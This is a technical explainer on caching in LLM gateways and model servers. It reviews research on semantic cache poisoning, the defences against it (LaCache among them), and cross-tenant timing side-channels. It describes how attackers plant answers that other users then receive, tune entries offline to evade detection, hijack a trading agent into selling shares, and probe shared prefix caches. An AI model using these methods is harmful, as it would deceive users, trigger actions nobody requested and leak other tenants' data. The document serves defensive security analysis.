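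That setting sent about 14% of candidates to the verifier, within its budget of 16%. The verifier caught 41 of the 50 unsafe answers it received and wrongly rejected 43 safe ones. The nine it missed were the only unsafe answers reused in this setting, and all nine involved a change in the conversation. Generating new answers instead of using the verifier would have prevented those nine reuses, but it would have reduced safe reuse by 13 percentage points.

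Two SafeCache settings were calibrated with a target of zero unsafe reuse. The "safety first" setting missed this target on 9 of the 20 test splits and the balanced setting missed it on 12, so the target is not a guarantee.

SafeCache's larger limitation is that it needs the relevant facts in writing. Its fixed rules cover a few kinds of explicit change, and the test data supplied the new context. A real gateway would have to get the father's current consent status from another system. Authorisation changes made up only 240 of the 13,911 test decisions, so the lack of unsafe hits among them is weak evidence of safety.

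### Checking an old answer against current documents

For assistants that search documents, the gateway can run the search again and check the stored answer against the new results. Shah (2026) tested this in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* by changing numbers in the source documents after a cache had stored its answers. An ordinary semantic cache then gave wrong answers to 35% of all queries on one dataset and 51.5% on another. Some of these errors came from the model itself, since the cache also gave wrong answers to about 15% of queries on the first dataset when people repeated a question.

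Shah's system, GroundedCache, reuses an answer only if the questions are similar, the two searches found mostly the same passages, those passages have the same version, and the new passages contain most of the important words in the answer. It reduced wrong cached answers to 0% and 1.5% of queries, mainly because it answered only 0.5% and 2% of queries from the cache.

Nearly all the benefit came from the word comparison, which by default requires at least 60% of the answer's important words to appear in the new passages. The comparison has the same weakness as SafeCache's average. If nine of an answer's ten important words still appear and the tenth is a dose that has changed, the answer scores 90% and passes. The comparison also ignores words shorter than three characters, so a change from "50" to "20" milligrams would not affect the score. The version check would catch both changes, provided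 someone updates the version when the document changes.

### What would an output check on a hit catch?

Rerunning the output check on every cache hit helps only if the check's input includes what changed. The pharmacy's stored answer, "Yes, most adults can safely take them together", does not name the drugs. Whether an answer can be reused depends on both the stored entry and the new question, and *Similarity Is Not Validity* notes that a classifier that reads a single text therefore cannot decide it.

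| What the check reads | A secret in the answer | Warfarin instead of paracetamol | A dose meant for pharmacists | A prescription now on hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | can catch | cannot catch | only with a rule against doses | cannot catch |
| The answer and the new question | can catch | can catch | only with a rule against doses | cannot catch |
| The answer, the new question and the current context | can catch | can catch | can catch | can catch, if the context includes the current status |

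"Can catch" means only that the check has the information it needs. A classifier trained to detect violence or hate speech may still miss a dangerous combination of drugs.

One of Pan and colleagues' baselines, Cache-Me, adds a filter that reads the old and new questions but not their context. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, the filter reduced unsafe hits from 340 to 223 without losing any safe ones. Many of the remaining unsafe hits probably depended on context that the filter did not read.

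Another baseline measured how naturally the stored answer followed the new question. Compared with similarity alone at a threshold of 0.80, its better version cut unsafe hits from 1,065 to 294, but it also cut safe hits from 5,690 to 2,607. About 10% of the answers it reused were still unsafe, so an answer can follow naturally from a question and still be wrong for the person asking.

The prescription is the hardest case because the assistant learns its status by calling a tool, and a cache hit skips the model that would make the call. Giving the output check more text does not help if nobody has fetched the new status. The application can look up the status before it contacts the cache, or the gateway can avoid caching such answers. API7's gateway skips semantic matching for requests that contain tool calls, although its exact cache still covers them. For answers with user-specific information,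 Google Cloud recommends no caching or a short lifetime, such as five minutes. With a five-minute lifetime, the pharmacy could still tell a customer to collect a prescription that a pharmacist had just put on hold.

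## Can an attacker plant an answer that passes the checks?

The pharmacy's cache returned a dangerous answer by accident because two questions looked alike. An attacker with an ordinary account can create such a match on purpose, which is called semantic cache poisoning. The attacker sends a request that leads the model to write the answer they want, and the gateway stores that answer and returns it when another user asks a question that looks similar.

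Suppose a parent asks the pharmacy's assistant, "Can I give aspirin to my child?" Aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness, in children, so the right answer is "Not without a doctor's advice." If an attacker has already planted "Yes, a low dose is safe for children" under a question that the cache treats as a match, the parent gets the planted answer and the model never receives the question. The example comes from Wu and colleagues, who also list planted advertising, attacks on a person's reputation, links to malicious websites and false refusals.

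The attacker does not need access to the cache's storage and does not alter anyone else's entries. Tricking a chatbot normally affects only the attacker's own conversation, but a shared cache passes the resulting answer on to other users. *Similarity Is Not Validity* points out that a cache hit goes straight to the user, whereas a model reads a false document planted in a search index before answering and may disregard it.

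### Why semantic caches are open to this

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, trace the problem to the cache key. If an exact cache's key covers the whole request, an attacker can reach a victim's entry only by sending exactly what the victim will send, and the model then gives its ordinary answer. A semantic cache has to match requests that differ, so it can also match questions that are close in the vector space but need different answers.

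A simple bound shows how loose matching produces wrong hits. Let h be the share of all questions for which the cache returns a particular answer, and g the share for which that answer is right. At most g of those hits can be right, so

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − g/h.

If an answer suits 2% of questions and the cache returns it for 2.5%, at least 1 − 2/2.5 = 20% of the hits are wrong. This bound isn't useful when the cache returns the answer for a smaller share of questions than it suits. It also describes ordinary traffic, not attacks, but an attacker can look for these wrong matches.

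### How often does the attack work?

Wu and colleagues presented their study at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can send requests and read the replies. The attacker targets a popular question because it is hard to predict what a particular person will ask. In some GPTCache tests the attacker also knew the cache's embedding model and settings, but in the cloud tests they knew neither.

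The text questions came from three public datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and MS MARCO (real Bing searches). The prompts for a cache of generated images were captions from a fourth dataset, Flickr30k. The researchers made 500 attempts in each case, with 1,000 other questions already in the cache.

| Cache | Similarity threshold | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
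| GPTCache, text | 0.8 | 88% |
| GPTCache, images | 0.8 | 81% |
| AWS | 0.75 | 82% |
| Azure | 0.8 | 89% |
| Alibaba | 0.8 | 87% |

The researchers got these results on their own installations with simulated users, so no real customers received a planted answer. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, a separate team, Wu, Ying and colleagues, got a planted answer back in 75% of tests on GPTCache at the same threshold. They say the project has since adopted fixes they proposed.

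Victims could get the planted answer even when they worded the question differently from the attacker. Wu and colleagues took 20 target questions and had a language model write 20 variations of each. When the attacker knew nothing about the cache's settings, 95.7% of the variations returned the planted answer. When the attacker had tuned the entry to one exact question, 70% did.

The success rate depended mostly on the similarity threshold and on competition from honest entries. Success barely changed until the threshold passed 0.95, then fell sharply, but few operators could use such a strict setting without missing many paraphrased questions. If the cache already holds a very similar question, the attacker's request may itself be a hit, so the gateway stores nothing new, or the honest entry may match the victim's question better. The number of entries made little difference in itself. Some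 attempts also failed because the model did not write the answer the attacker wanted.

Competition protects a cache less if users can skip the lookup and still have their answers stored, as GPTCache optionally allows. A bypass setting should turn off both lookup and storage, as the header in Higress does.

### How long does a planted answer last?

GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and discards the oldest when it is full. The study's 500 simulated users together sent about two requests a second. At that rate, replacing every entry would take at least eight minutes, and longer if some requests were cache hits.

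Wu and colleagues assumed that cache entries in Alibaba's gateway expire after 10 seconds. An attacker would then have to renew a planted answer about 8,600 times a day, which they estimated would cost $0.90. But according to Higress' *AI 缓存*, the Chinese documentation for the gateway's cache plugin, the 10-second default is how long the gateway waits for the cache service to respond. The default lifetime of an entry is 0, which means it never expires. With these defaults, one successful request could affect users until somebody cleared the cache.

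Kong keeps entries for five minutes by default, and APISIX keeps semantic entries for 24 hours. Shorter lifetimes help an operator recover from an attack, but they would not deter attackers, because renewing an entry every five minutes would cost about three cents a day at the prices in the study.

Wu and colleagues told the companies about their findings. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to the plugin's documentation, although the Chinese page had none as of July 2026. AWS and Azure said they were still investigating.

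### What happens when the cached answer is an action?

Zhang and colleagues built an automated attack, CacheAttack, and tested it on both cached answers that are displayed and cached answers that an AI agent acts on. One part of the program proposes requests, and another tests whether the cache matches them to the target question. The first version runs every test on the real service, which is slow and easy to notice. The second runs most tests on a public embedding model and contacts the service only to confirm promising results, so an operator who watches for bursts of odd requests may see very little.

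| Cache | Hit rate, first version | Hit rate, second version |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| AWS | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure | 88.3% | 86.7% |

Keeping the choice of embedding model secret gives only partial protection. The hit rate was 92–94% when the attacker prepared requests with the same embedding model as the cache, and 50–87% with a different one.

In the agent test, each cache entry held a call to a software tool and the result of that call. The attack achieved a hit rate of 90.6%. The agent's rate of choosing the correct tool fell from 93.2% to 8.7%, and the accuracy of its final answers fell from 87% to 3.2%. (The paper's formula for the figures under attack does not quite match this description, but its discussion treats them as losses of accuracy.)

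Zhang and colleagues also built a financial agent that could place trades. A user asked it about market news, which should have produced cautious advice and no trade. But the cache returned a planted entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares, and the agent placed the order on the user's account. A content filter would not flag a sell order as offensive, so the agent needs a separate check, before it places a trade, that the user asked for it. Gateways can also avoid semantic matching for requests that involve tools, as API7's does.

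### Would the right order of checks stop it?

In the strictest of the eight orderings, the input check runs before the lookup, and the output check runs both before the gateway stores an answer and on every cache hit.

1. The attacker's request contains no private data or forbidden subject, so the input check allows it.
2. The model writes, "Yes, a low dose is safe for children." The output check finds no secret or abuse, and the gateway stores the answer.
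3. The parent's question passes the input check and matches the planted entry.
4. The output check reads the same sentence again and allows it again.

This order ensures that the checks run on the text, but they still cannot detect a false statement unless they are designed to. How much the order helps therefore depends on what the attacker plants.

| Planted answer | Can an ordinary output check stop it? |
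|---|---|
| A link to a malicious website | yes, if it compares links with a list of known threats |
| An insult about a public figure | often, if it has a rule against abuse |
| False medical advice | only if it checks medical facts |
| A recommendation for an obscure brand | probably not |
| A refusal to help | no, because a refusal contains nothing harmful |

For the first two rows, the gateway must check answers before storing them. If it stores answers first and skips the check on cache hits, an attacker can plant openly harmful text. An attacker can also do this while a filter is in alert mode or fails open and, unlike an ordinary user, may test for such gaps.

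#### How well do existing filters work?

Wu and colleagues tried three kinds of filter that inspect the attacker's request, then designed one that inspects the cached answer. They scored each on precision (the share of flagged items that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious items that it flagged). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Filter | What it looks for | F1 |
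|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | unnatural wording in the request | 0.37 |
| Paraphrasing | a match that disappears when the request is reworded | 0.53 |
| Majority vote of three classifiers | attempts to override the model's instructions | 0.50 |
| Wu and colleagues' own defence | an answer that does not fit the new question | 0.87 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The perplexity filter caught nearly every attack, but only about 22% of what it flagged was malicious. The classifiers raised no false alarms and caught at least 95% of blatant attempts to override the model. But they caught only about a third of a second kind of attack, which read like normal requests, and none of a third kind when the attacker did not know the cache's settings.

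The researchers' defence measures how unlikely the cached answer is as a reply to the new question. It works best for factual questions. For example, a planted answer about Mount Fuji is an unlikely reply to a question about the world's highest mountain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can miss a planted answer to an open question, such as which virtual reality headset is best, because praise for an obscure brand is a natural reply.

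This defence did less well in later tests reported in *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). When the attacker optimised entries to read naturally, the cache still returned 41–72% of the planted answers. This range covers only attempts in which the model had written the answer the attacker wanted, and the researchers had set the filter to reject 5% of legitimate hits.

A false alarm does less harm here than in ordinary moderation. If a filter wrongly rejects a cached answer, the gateway can treat the lookup as a miss and call the model, so the user waits a little longer but still gets an answer. Operators can therefore make these filters stricter than filters that block people.

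### How does LaCache compare answers?

LaCache relies on the fact that an attacker can choose the wording of a planted question but has no influence over what the model would say to the victim. It works like this:

1. The gateway looks in the cache as usual. If nothing matches, the model answers normally.
2. If a stored question matches, the model starts a fresh answer to the new question and stops after 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words.
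3. LaCache turns this opening and the first 20 tokens of the cached answer into vectors and compares them.
4. If they are similar enough, the gateway returns the cached answer. Otherwise the model finishes the fresh one, and the gateway stores that.

With the default models, LaCache requires a similarity of at least 0.80 between the questions and at least 0.70 between the openings. In the aspirin example, the questions scored 0.825 but the openings only 0.611, so LaCache would reject the planted answer.

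#### What does the guarantee cover?

Liang and colleagues prove that this catches an attack with high probability, assuming that the planted answer differs enough in meaning from the genuine one and that the openings preserve most of that difference.

Let D be the distance between the two full answers (1 minus their cosine similarity), and let A be the fraction of that distance that remains when only the openings are compared. The openings are then A × D apart. If this exceeds a boundary δ, LaCache rejects the cached answer with probability at least 1 − p, where p is the chance that the matching method wrongly matches two texts more than δ apart. For example, if D is 0.40, A is 0.9 and δ is 0.30, the openings are 0.36 apart, which is over the boundary.

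The guarantee holds however the attacker words the request, even if the attacker knows which models the gateway uses. In the experiments, more than 95% of the planted answers were far enough from the genuine ones, and A averaged between 0.93 and 1.01. But in more than half of the pairs, at least one answer was no longer than 20 tokens. The evidence is therefore weaker for assistants that write several paragraphs, where the opening is a much smaller part of the answer.

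#### How much protection does it give, and at what cost?

Liang and colleagues tested four types of attack, with 500 attempts each. Without a defence, the cache returned 80–97% of the answers that attackers had planted. With LaCache, it returned 0%, 1% and 4% for three of the types and 14% for the fourth, in which the planted answers imitated the style of genuine ones.

LaCache kept 93% of legitimate hits when users reworded a question. The rate fell to about 88% when users asked the same question with different conversational lead-ins, because the lead-in can change how the answer begins.

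Generating the opening took 108.5 milliseconds per match, or 68.6 with a faster method built into the model. Adding a small separate model reduced this to 50. The average cost of a request is

lookup + h × opening + (1 − h × a) × full answer,

where h is the share of requests that match a stored question and a is the share of those matches that LaCache accepts. In one of the paper's settings, with answers of 256 tokens and matches for 30% of requests, a request costs 142.9 GPU-milliseconds without a cache, 100.8 with an ordinary cache and 106.5 with LaCache. That last figure assumes that LaCache accepts every match. If it accepts 93%, the cost rises to about 110, and LaCache keeps about 79% of the saving.

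In four other settings, Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache keeps 73–97% of the saving, again assuming it accepts every match. Very short answers are the exception. With 32-token answers and matches for 10% of requests, LaCache costs slightly more than having no cache.

#### What can an attacker still do?

LaCache can miss a false answer that resembles the true one. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the cached answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" scores 0.824 against the opening of a genuine answer, which would name Canberra. A planted claim that water boils at 80 degrees Celsius at sea level scores 0.827. Both scores are above the 0.70 threshold, so LaCache would return these answers. A threshold of 0.83 would stop both, but it would also reject more than a tenth of legitimate hits. The paper excludes subtle misinformation from its guarantee and suggests that such misinformation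 has limited value to attackers. For a pharmacy, though, a wrong dose in an otherwise correct sentence could be the most harmful kind of answer.

An attacker can also plant an answer that begins correctly and turns false after the 20th token. In tests, 15–17% of all such attempts got past both comparisons. Liang and colleagues read the 34 successful answers from one test and found that 29 gave the genuine answer first, often followed by a statement that contradicted it. The contradiction would make many readers suspicious, but an attacker could add a malicious link or an advertisement to the end of a correct answer without contradicting anything. The output check before the store reads the whole answer, so it is still useful alongside LaCache.

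Attackers who knew about LaCache and tried to satisfy both comparisons at once mostly failed. One type of attack succeeded in 4 of 200 attempts, and the other never succeeded. At the measured success rate of about 0.55% per attempt, an attacker would need about 125 attempts for an even chance of success, and ordinary rate limits might well reveal that many attempts.

### How do the defences compare?

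*Similarity Is Not Validity* tested LaCache, several other defences and a new one of its own on about 2,400 planted entries. The researchers set each defence to reject about 5% of legitimate hits. The table shows the share of all attempts in which the cache returned the planted answer. The "short and fluent" entries were about as long as ordinary questions and read much like them.

| Defence | Short and fluent entries | Wu and colleagues' attack | CacheAttack-style entries |
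|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| Stricter similarity threshold | 22.0% | 48.6% | 4.1% |
| Harmful-content classifier | 21.3% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Wu and colleagues' defence | 4.8% | 27.8% | 46.1% |
| LaCache | 5.6% | 44.9% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge | 6.4% | 23.6% | 0.0% |
| The paper's own defence | 0.6% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

LaCache did much worse against Wu and colleagues' attack in this test than in its own tests, probably because the planted answers were worded more like genuine ones. Liang and colleagues used a mixture that included refusals, advertisements and malicious links, whereas this test used short factual errors, such as the wrong person's name.

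The harmful-content classifier is the closest thing in the table to an ordinary safety filter. It stopped the CacheAttack-style entries, whose text looks suspicious, but missed many of the fluent ones. A language model acting as judge did better but took 4.4 seconds per hit, longer than many model calls. That judge compared only the two questions. When the researchers also showed it the stored answer, it flagged 30% of one set of legitimate hits in all ten of its votes, so no setting could keep false alarms to 5% and still block attacks.

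The paper's own defence checks whether a stored question contains material that the new question lacks, and whether that material influenced the answer. It does most of its processing when the gateway stores an entry, so it adds only 0.02–0.11 milliseconds to a cache hit. It had the best results against the fluent attacks, but its designers ran the comparison and other teams have not repeated it.

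This defence works only if the stored question includes everything the attacker wrote. Some caches, including those in Higress and APISIX by default, compare only the latest message. An attacker could then use earlier messages to influence an answer that the gateway stores under an innocent-looking question, and checking that question would not reveal the influence. The safest fix is to compare all the text a user controls. LaCache is less exposed to this gap because it compares answers.

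### Does partitioning solve the problem?

If each user has a separate cache partition and the gateway identifies users correctly, an attacker's planted answers can reach only the attacker, however convincing they are. According to Traefik's *Semantic Cache*, the vendor's gateway keeps callers' answers separate unless the operator turns on sharing.

Giving each user a separate partition lowers the hit rate. In the earlier example of one question asked 100 times, it cut the hits from 99 to 60. If LaCache kept 93% of the shared cache's hits, it would get about 92. That would save far more model calls than partitioning by user, but some planted answers would get through.

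Giving each client its own partition loses few cache hits and keeps outsiders away from a company's answers, but it does not stop a malicious employee or someone using a stolen account at the same company. It also does not protect the pharmacy's public assistant, because all its customers belong to one tenant.

An attacker still has one way to plant an answer when each user has a separate cache partition. If an assistant reads a web page or email with hidden instructions, the user's own request can produce a bad answer, and the gateway may store it in that user's partition. The user could then get the same answer again after the page or email is gone.

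The operator of a public assistant can also limit who writes to the shared cache. The pharmacy could have a pharmacist approve answers to its few hundred most common questions, let every customer read those entries, and send all other questions to the model without storing the replies. An attacker's questions could then never add an answer to the cache, but the pharmacy would save nothing on questions outside the approved list.

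## Do caches inside the model server raise the same problem?

Even if the pharmacy never stores the model's replies to unapproved questions, the model server's prefix cache may keep intermediate computation from those questions.

This cache cannot replay a blocked answer. After a hit, the model still writes a new reply, as OpenAI confirms in its prompt caching guide, and the output check can inspect that reply.

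Matching is also exact and starts from the first token of the prompt, so if the pharmacy's two assistants have different system prompts, they share nothing after the point where those prompts first differ. Weak hash functions once allowed an exception. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu and colleagues made different texts share a cache entry, which changed what the model processed and could hide text from a content review. vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, has since fixed this.

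A prefix cache can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same opening text. The model starts its reply sooner after a hit, and many providers also report how many input tokens came from the cache.

Suppose someone at Birch has what looks like a leaked copy of Alder's redundancy plan. Both companies use the same payroll assistant with the same instructions, so the person pastes the plan into it. If the reply starts unusually quickly, someone has probably sent that document recently, which suggests it is genuine. The person doesn't learn who sent it or what the model answered.

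### How vLLM separates two tenants

vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and gives each full block a hash. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, each hash covers the block's own tokens, the hash of the block before it, and any extra values. One of those values is an optional salt, a piece of text that the sender adds to the request and that goes into the first block:

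h₁ = hash(tokens 1–16, salt)

h₂ = hash(h₁, tokens 17–32)

h₃ = hash(h₂, tokens 33–48)

Suppose Alder sends a prompt of 48 tokens, and Birch sends one with the same first 40.

| Birch's tokens | No salt | A different salt for each company |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | reused from Alder | computed again |
| 17–32 | reused from Alder | computed again |
| 33–48 | computed again | computed again |

Without a salt, Birch reuses 32 tokens. The third block matches only 8 of its 16 tokens, so its hash differs. If the companies have different salts, their first hashes differ, and so do all the later ones, because each hash feeds into the next. Each company can still reuse its own cached blocks.

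vLLM's *Security* page says that all requests can share cached prefixes unless the sender supplies a `cache_salt`. It recommends a long random value instead of a company name, because anyone who guesses a tenant's salt can probe that tenant's cache. A gateway should set the salt itself and overwrite any value the caller sends. Some hosted services, including Weights & Biases' inference service, offer the same control.

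The severity of the timing leak depends on the setup. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025), rates its severity at 2.6 out of 10 and describes the attack as complex. But vLLM's security page cites research that used timing to distinguish cached from uncached text almost perfectly with a shared opening of only 8 tokens.

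### Who shares a cache at the main providers?

OpenAI and Anthropic both keep each organisation's cache separate. Anthropic also separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account, but not on every platform that sells its Claude models.

| Service | Who can share a cached prefix |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | one organisation, within one processing region |
| Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry | one workspace |
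| Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | one organisation |
| A company's own vLLM server | everyone who uses it, unless requests carry salts |

Anthropic keeps a cached prefix for five minutes by default and restarts that period each time a request uses it. OpenAI keeps one for at least 30 minutes on GPT-5.6 and later models, and customers cannot clear it manually. On Azure, Microsoft keeps prefixes for up to 24 hours by default for OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4. A longer lifetime saves more computation but gives a prober more time to detect a cached prefix.

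### How a gateway can undo this separation

These boundaries protect a company that calls the provider through its own account. But a gateway may send all its customers' requests through a single account, which the provider treats as one organisation. Those customers can then share a prefix cache even though they have separate keys at the gateway.

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested this on OpenRouter, a commercial gateway that gives customers access to many providers' models. Each trial had three steps:

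1. Send a new random prompt to measure the response time without a cache hit.
2. Send a different random prompt of 4,096 tokens, playing the victim.
3. Send a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens, playing the attacker.

Fahey ran 250 trials in each of six setups for each of three providers, using one model per provider. The requests went directly to the provider, through OpenRouter's own provider account, or through OpenRouter with the user's own provider key. For each route, the victim and attacker used either the same account or different ones. With different accounts, the results were:

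| Provider | Direct | OpenRouter's account | User's own key through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | no sharing found | cache hits in 100% of trials | no sharing found |
| Fireworks | no sharing found | replies started after 0.386 seconds on average, against 0.428 without a hit | no sharing found |
| OpenAI | no sharing found | cache hits in 4.8% of trials | no sharing found |

The evidence is strong for Groq and Fireworks. The OpenAI result falls well short of Fahey's criterion of hits in more than half of the trials. But long random prompts almost never match by accident, so even a few hits suggest some sharing. OpenAI keeps cached prefixes on individual machines, so many of the probes may have missed because they reached a different machine from the one that handled the victim's prompt.

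These tests ran in November and December 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey granted access.

A larger study in August 2026 found the same problem in other gateways. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, connected five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM, to OpenAI and Anthropic. None of the five tied a customer to a particular provider credential by default. The researchers then gave two customers, here called Alice and Bob, one shared credential and sent four requests. With OpenAI, every gateway produced the same counts:

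| Request | Cached tokens reported | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a new random text | 0 | the text was not in the cache |
| Bob sends the same text | 1,408 | Bob can detect Alice's request |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 | the cache is working |
| Bob sends a different random text | 0 | new text does not count as a hit |

If the gateway kept the customers apart, the second count would be 0 and the third would still be 1,408. The third request is needed to check that a zero for Bob doesn't just mean the cache failed to store the text. An operator can run this test on its own gateway with two trial accounts.

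Sun and colleagues also retested OpenRouter, selecting 28 of its most heavily used models. They found cache sharing between accounts on at least one route for 12 models and no sharing on the tested route for one. Results for another 11 were inconclusive, and they did not test the remaining four.

Reading unknown text is much harder than confirming a guess. In one controlled test through a commercial gateway, the researchers recovered a sequence of eight words, each from a list of four, by checking which word extended the match. The experiment took 258 requests. With a list of 2,048 words, the same procedure would need 98,370. In two other live runs, a single failed lookup stopped it.

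### Can a gateway keep its customers apart?

The clearest fix is to give each customer a separate provider account or workspace, but large gateways can run out of them. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI does not let its customers create additional organisations on their own. A gateway's customers can also use their own provider keys, which worked in Fahey's tests.

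The gateway can also label each request with OpenAI's `prompt_cache_key`. Fahey described the key as a routing hint that made sharing less likely but did not rule it out. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI's current guide says separate keys help prevent one user from probing for another's cache hits. However, the guide describes the effect as "separate cache accounting", which concerns token counts and bills. It does not say whether response times also stay independent, so an operator can't assume that they do.

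Sun and colleagues tested a version in which the gateway computes this key from the customer's authenticated identity and a secret. On one gateway connected to OpenAI, cache hits between customers fell from 3 out of 3 to 0 out of 3, and customers still hit their own entries. The key has to reach the provider on every route, including retries and fallbacks. In another test, LiteLLM's chat route dropped the key, and the customers shared a cache again.

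Separating everything can be expensive because many customers begin with the same long public instructions. Sun and colleagues modelled 5,713 requests and estimated that complete separation made the input 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive as full sharing. Sharing only the public instructions, and separating customers before the first private token, added 1.7–2.5%. The boundary has to line up with the cache's blocks, or a few private tokens may end up in the shared part. vLLM's salt cannot make this split because it goes into the first block, so it separates the public instructions as well.

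### Why delaying the reply may not hide a hit

A server could stop reporting cached tokens and hold back each fast reply until a normal one would have arrived. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) explains why this may not be enough. Skipping the cached work still frees the server earlier, so requests waiting behind the cache hit also finish earlier.

Model servers work in steps, each with a limit on the number of tokens. Suppose the limit is 1,000, and an attacker sends three requests in a row to an idle server:

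- a probe of 700 tokens, whose first 600 may be in the cache
- a follow-up request of 900 tokens
- a second follow-up request of 1,000 tokens.

If the 600 tokens are in the cache, the server has to process only 100 tokens for the probe. The first follow-up then fits into the same step, and the second fills the next one. If the 600 tokens are not in the cache, the probe takes up 700 tokens of the first step and pushes part of each follow-up into a later step.

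| Request | Finishes, if the text is in the cache | Finishes, if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | step 1 | step 1 |
| First follow-up | step 1 | step 2 |
| Second follow-up | step 2 | step 3 |

The attacker learns nothing from the probe's own timing here, but both follow-up requests arrive a step earlier after a hit. The attacker can therefore tell whether the probe hit from these follow-up requests, which contain none of the victim's text.

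Sun and Xiao measured this with an "advantage" score, the chance that a test answers "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the chance that it does so when the text is not. A random guess scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. For a hit of only 16 tokens on an idle vLLM server, a test based on the probe's own response time scored 0.07, while one based on the follow-up requests scored 0.987.

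In their main experiment, the server also handled a recorded stream of ordinary traffic. One probe, surrounded by the attacker's other requests, detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. This held for one vLLM server running at up to half its capacity, under three conditions:

- no other request arrived during the short reading window
- no request jumped the queue
- the server had room for the attacker's requests and still held the victim's text.

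To meet the first condition, the attacker sends a burst of requests. For a 1,024-token text at half capacity, the burst was 51 requests in about 76 milliseconds.

The attack was less reliable when these conditions did not hold. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the server had sometimes already discarded the victim's text. With four servers taking requests in turn, the advantage of a single probe for a 1,024-token text was only 0.02 to 0.11, because the probe usually reached the wrong server. A gateway whose input checks take varying amounts of time might also break up the burst, but Sun and Xiao did not test that or measure any commercial service. Their attack can only confirm a text the attacker already has.

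A positive result is also less reliable when the guessed text is unlikely to be in the cache. If one in 100 candidate texts is cached, the experiment's error bounds guarantee that a "cached" reading is right at least 62% of the time. If only one in 1,000 is cached, that minimum falls to 14%.

Adding random delays to every reply helps only if the delays are long. To cut the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, which would cancel much of the benefit of caching. They also prove that if tenants can learn nothing about each other's text, none of them can gain any speed from it. They therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another. The gateway often has to supply the salt, because the model server may not know which customer sent the request.

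### Why partitioning comes before the lookup

A response cache gives a stronger timing signal than a cache inside the model server, because a hit skips the whole model call rather than just part of the work on the prompt. Some gateways also label hits in a response header. With a semantic cache, the prober does not need the victim's exact words.

Partitioning results by customer after the lookup can leak information even if the gateway never releases another customer's answer. Suppose the gateway searches one shared cache and checks permissions only when it finds a cached answer, and someone at Birch asks, "Is Alder closing its Leeds office?"

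- If Alder has asked the same question, the gateway finds the stored answer, sees that Birch may not read it, and refuses almost immediately.
- If nobody has asked, the gateway calls the model, which replies a few seconds later that it doesn't know.

Birch can infer from the quick refusal that someone at Alder has been asking about the closure. Treating the forbidden entry as a miss would hide most of the difference, but the extra permission check could still add a small delay. The gateway should authenticate the caller first, work out which partition the caller may use, and search only there. Alder's entry then has no effect on Birch's lookup. Checking the entry's owner after a hit is still a useful backup.

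### Can a blocked request leave a prefix behind?

A gateway can save time by calling the model while the input check is still running, then discarding the reply if the check blocks the request. The user never sees a discarded reply, but the model server has already started processing the prompt.

vLLM's design suggests that some of this work could remain in the cache. vLLM adds full blocks to the cache as soon as it allocates space for them, so that other requests in the same batch can use them. After a request finishes, its blocks stay until the server needs the memory. The documentation does not specify whether blocks also stay when the gateway cancels a request halfway.

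With commercial providers, the timing of the cancellation may matter. Anthropic makes a cached prefix available only once the first response starts, so cancelling before then might leave nothing in the cache. But a prefix can stay cached without a finished answer, since both Anthropic and OpenAI let customers fill the cache in advance with a request that produces no output.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a blocked request leaves a cached prefix that another user can detect. To detect one, the other user would need to share the cache and know or guess the opening text. Giving each tenant a separate salt or provider account would keep other tenants from detecting it.

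The more certain problem is that the model server has already received the text. If the input check is meant to keep card numbers from an outside provider, a "block" verdict that arrives after the call has started is too late, even if nothing stays in the cache. For that kind of check, the gateway has to wait for the verdict before sending the prompt.

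## How much of the saving is lost if checks run first?

Running the input check before the cache lookup slows down only the hits, because a miss has to wait for the check in either order. Let h be the share of requests that the cache can answer, c the time for the input check, l the time for the lookup and g the time the model takes to write an answer. If nearly all requests pass the check, the mean response times are

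- lookup first: l + (1 − h) × (c + g)
- check first: c + l + (1 − h) × g.

The difference is h × c, the check's time multiplied by the hit rate.

For illustration, take a hit rate of 30%, a 50 ms check, a 10 ms lookup and 2,000 ms for the model's answer:

| Order | A single hit | Mean of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | none | 2,050 ms |
| Lookup first | 10 ms | 1,445 ms |
| Check first | 60 ms | 1,460 ms |

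The cache saves 605 ms per request if the lookup runs first and 590 ms if the safety check does. Checking first loses 15 ms, or 2.5% of the saving. When the lookup is fast, the share lost is about c / (c + g), so it hardly depends on the hit rate.

When checks run first, a cache hit takes 60 ms instead of 10 ms. Someone reading a chat window probably wouldn't notice, but a program that makes 100 cached calls in a row would wait 6 seconds instead of 1.

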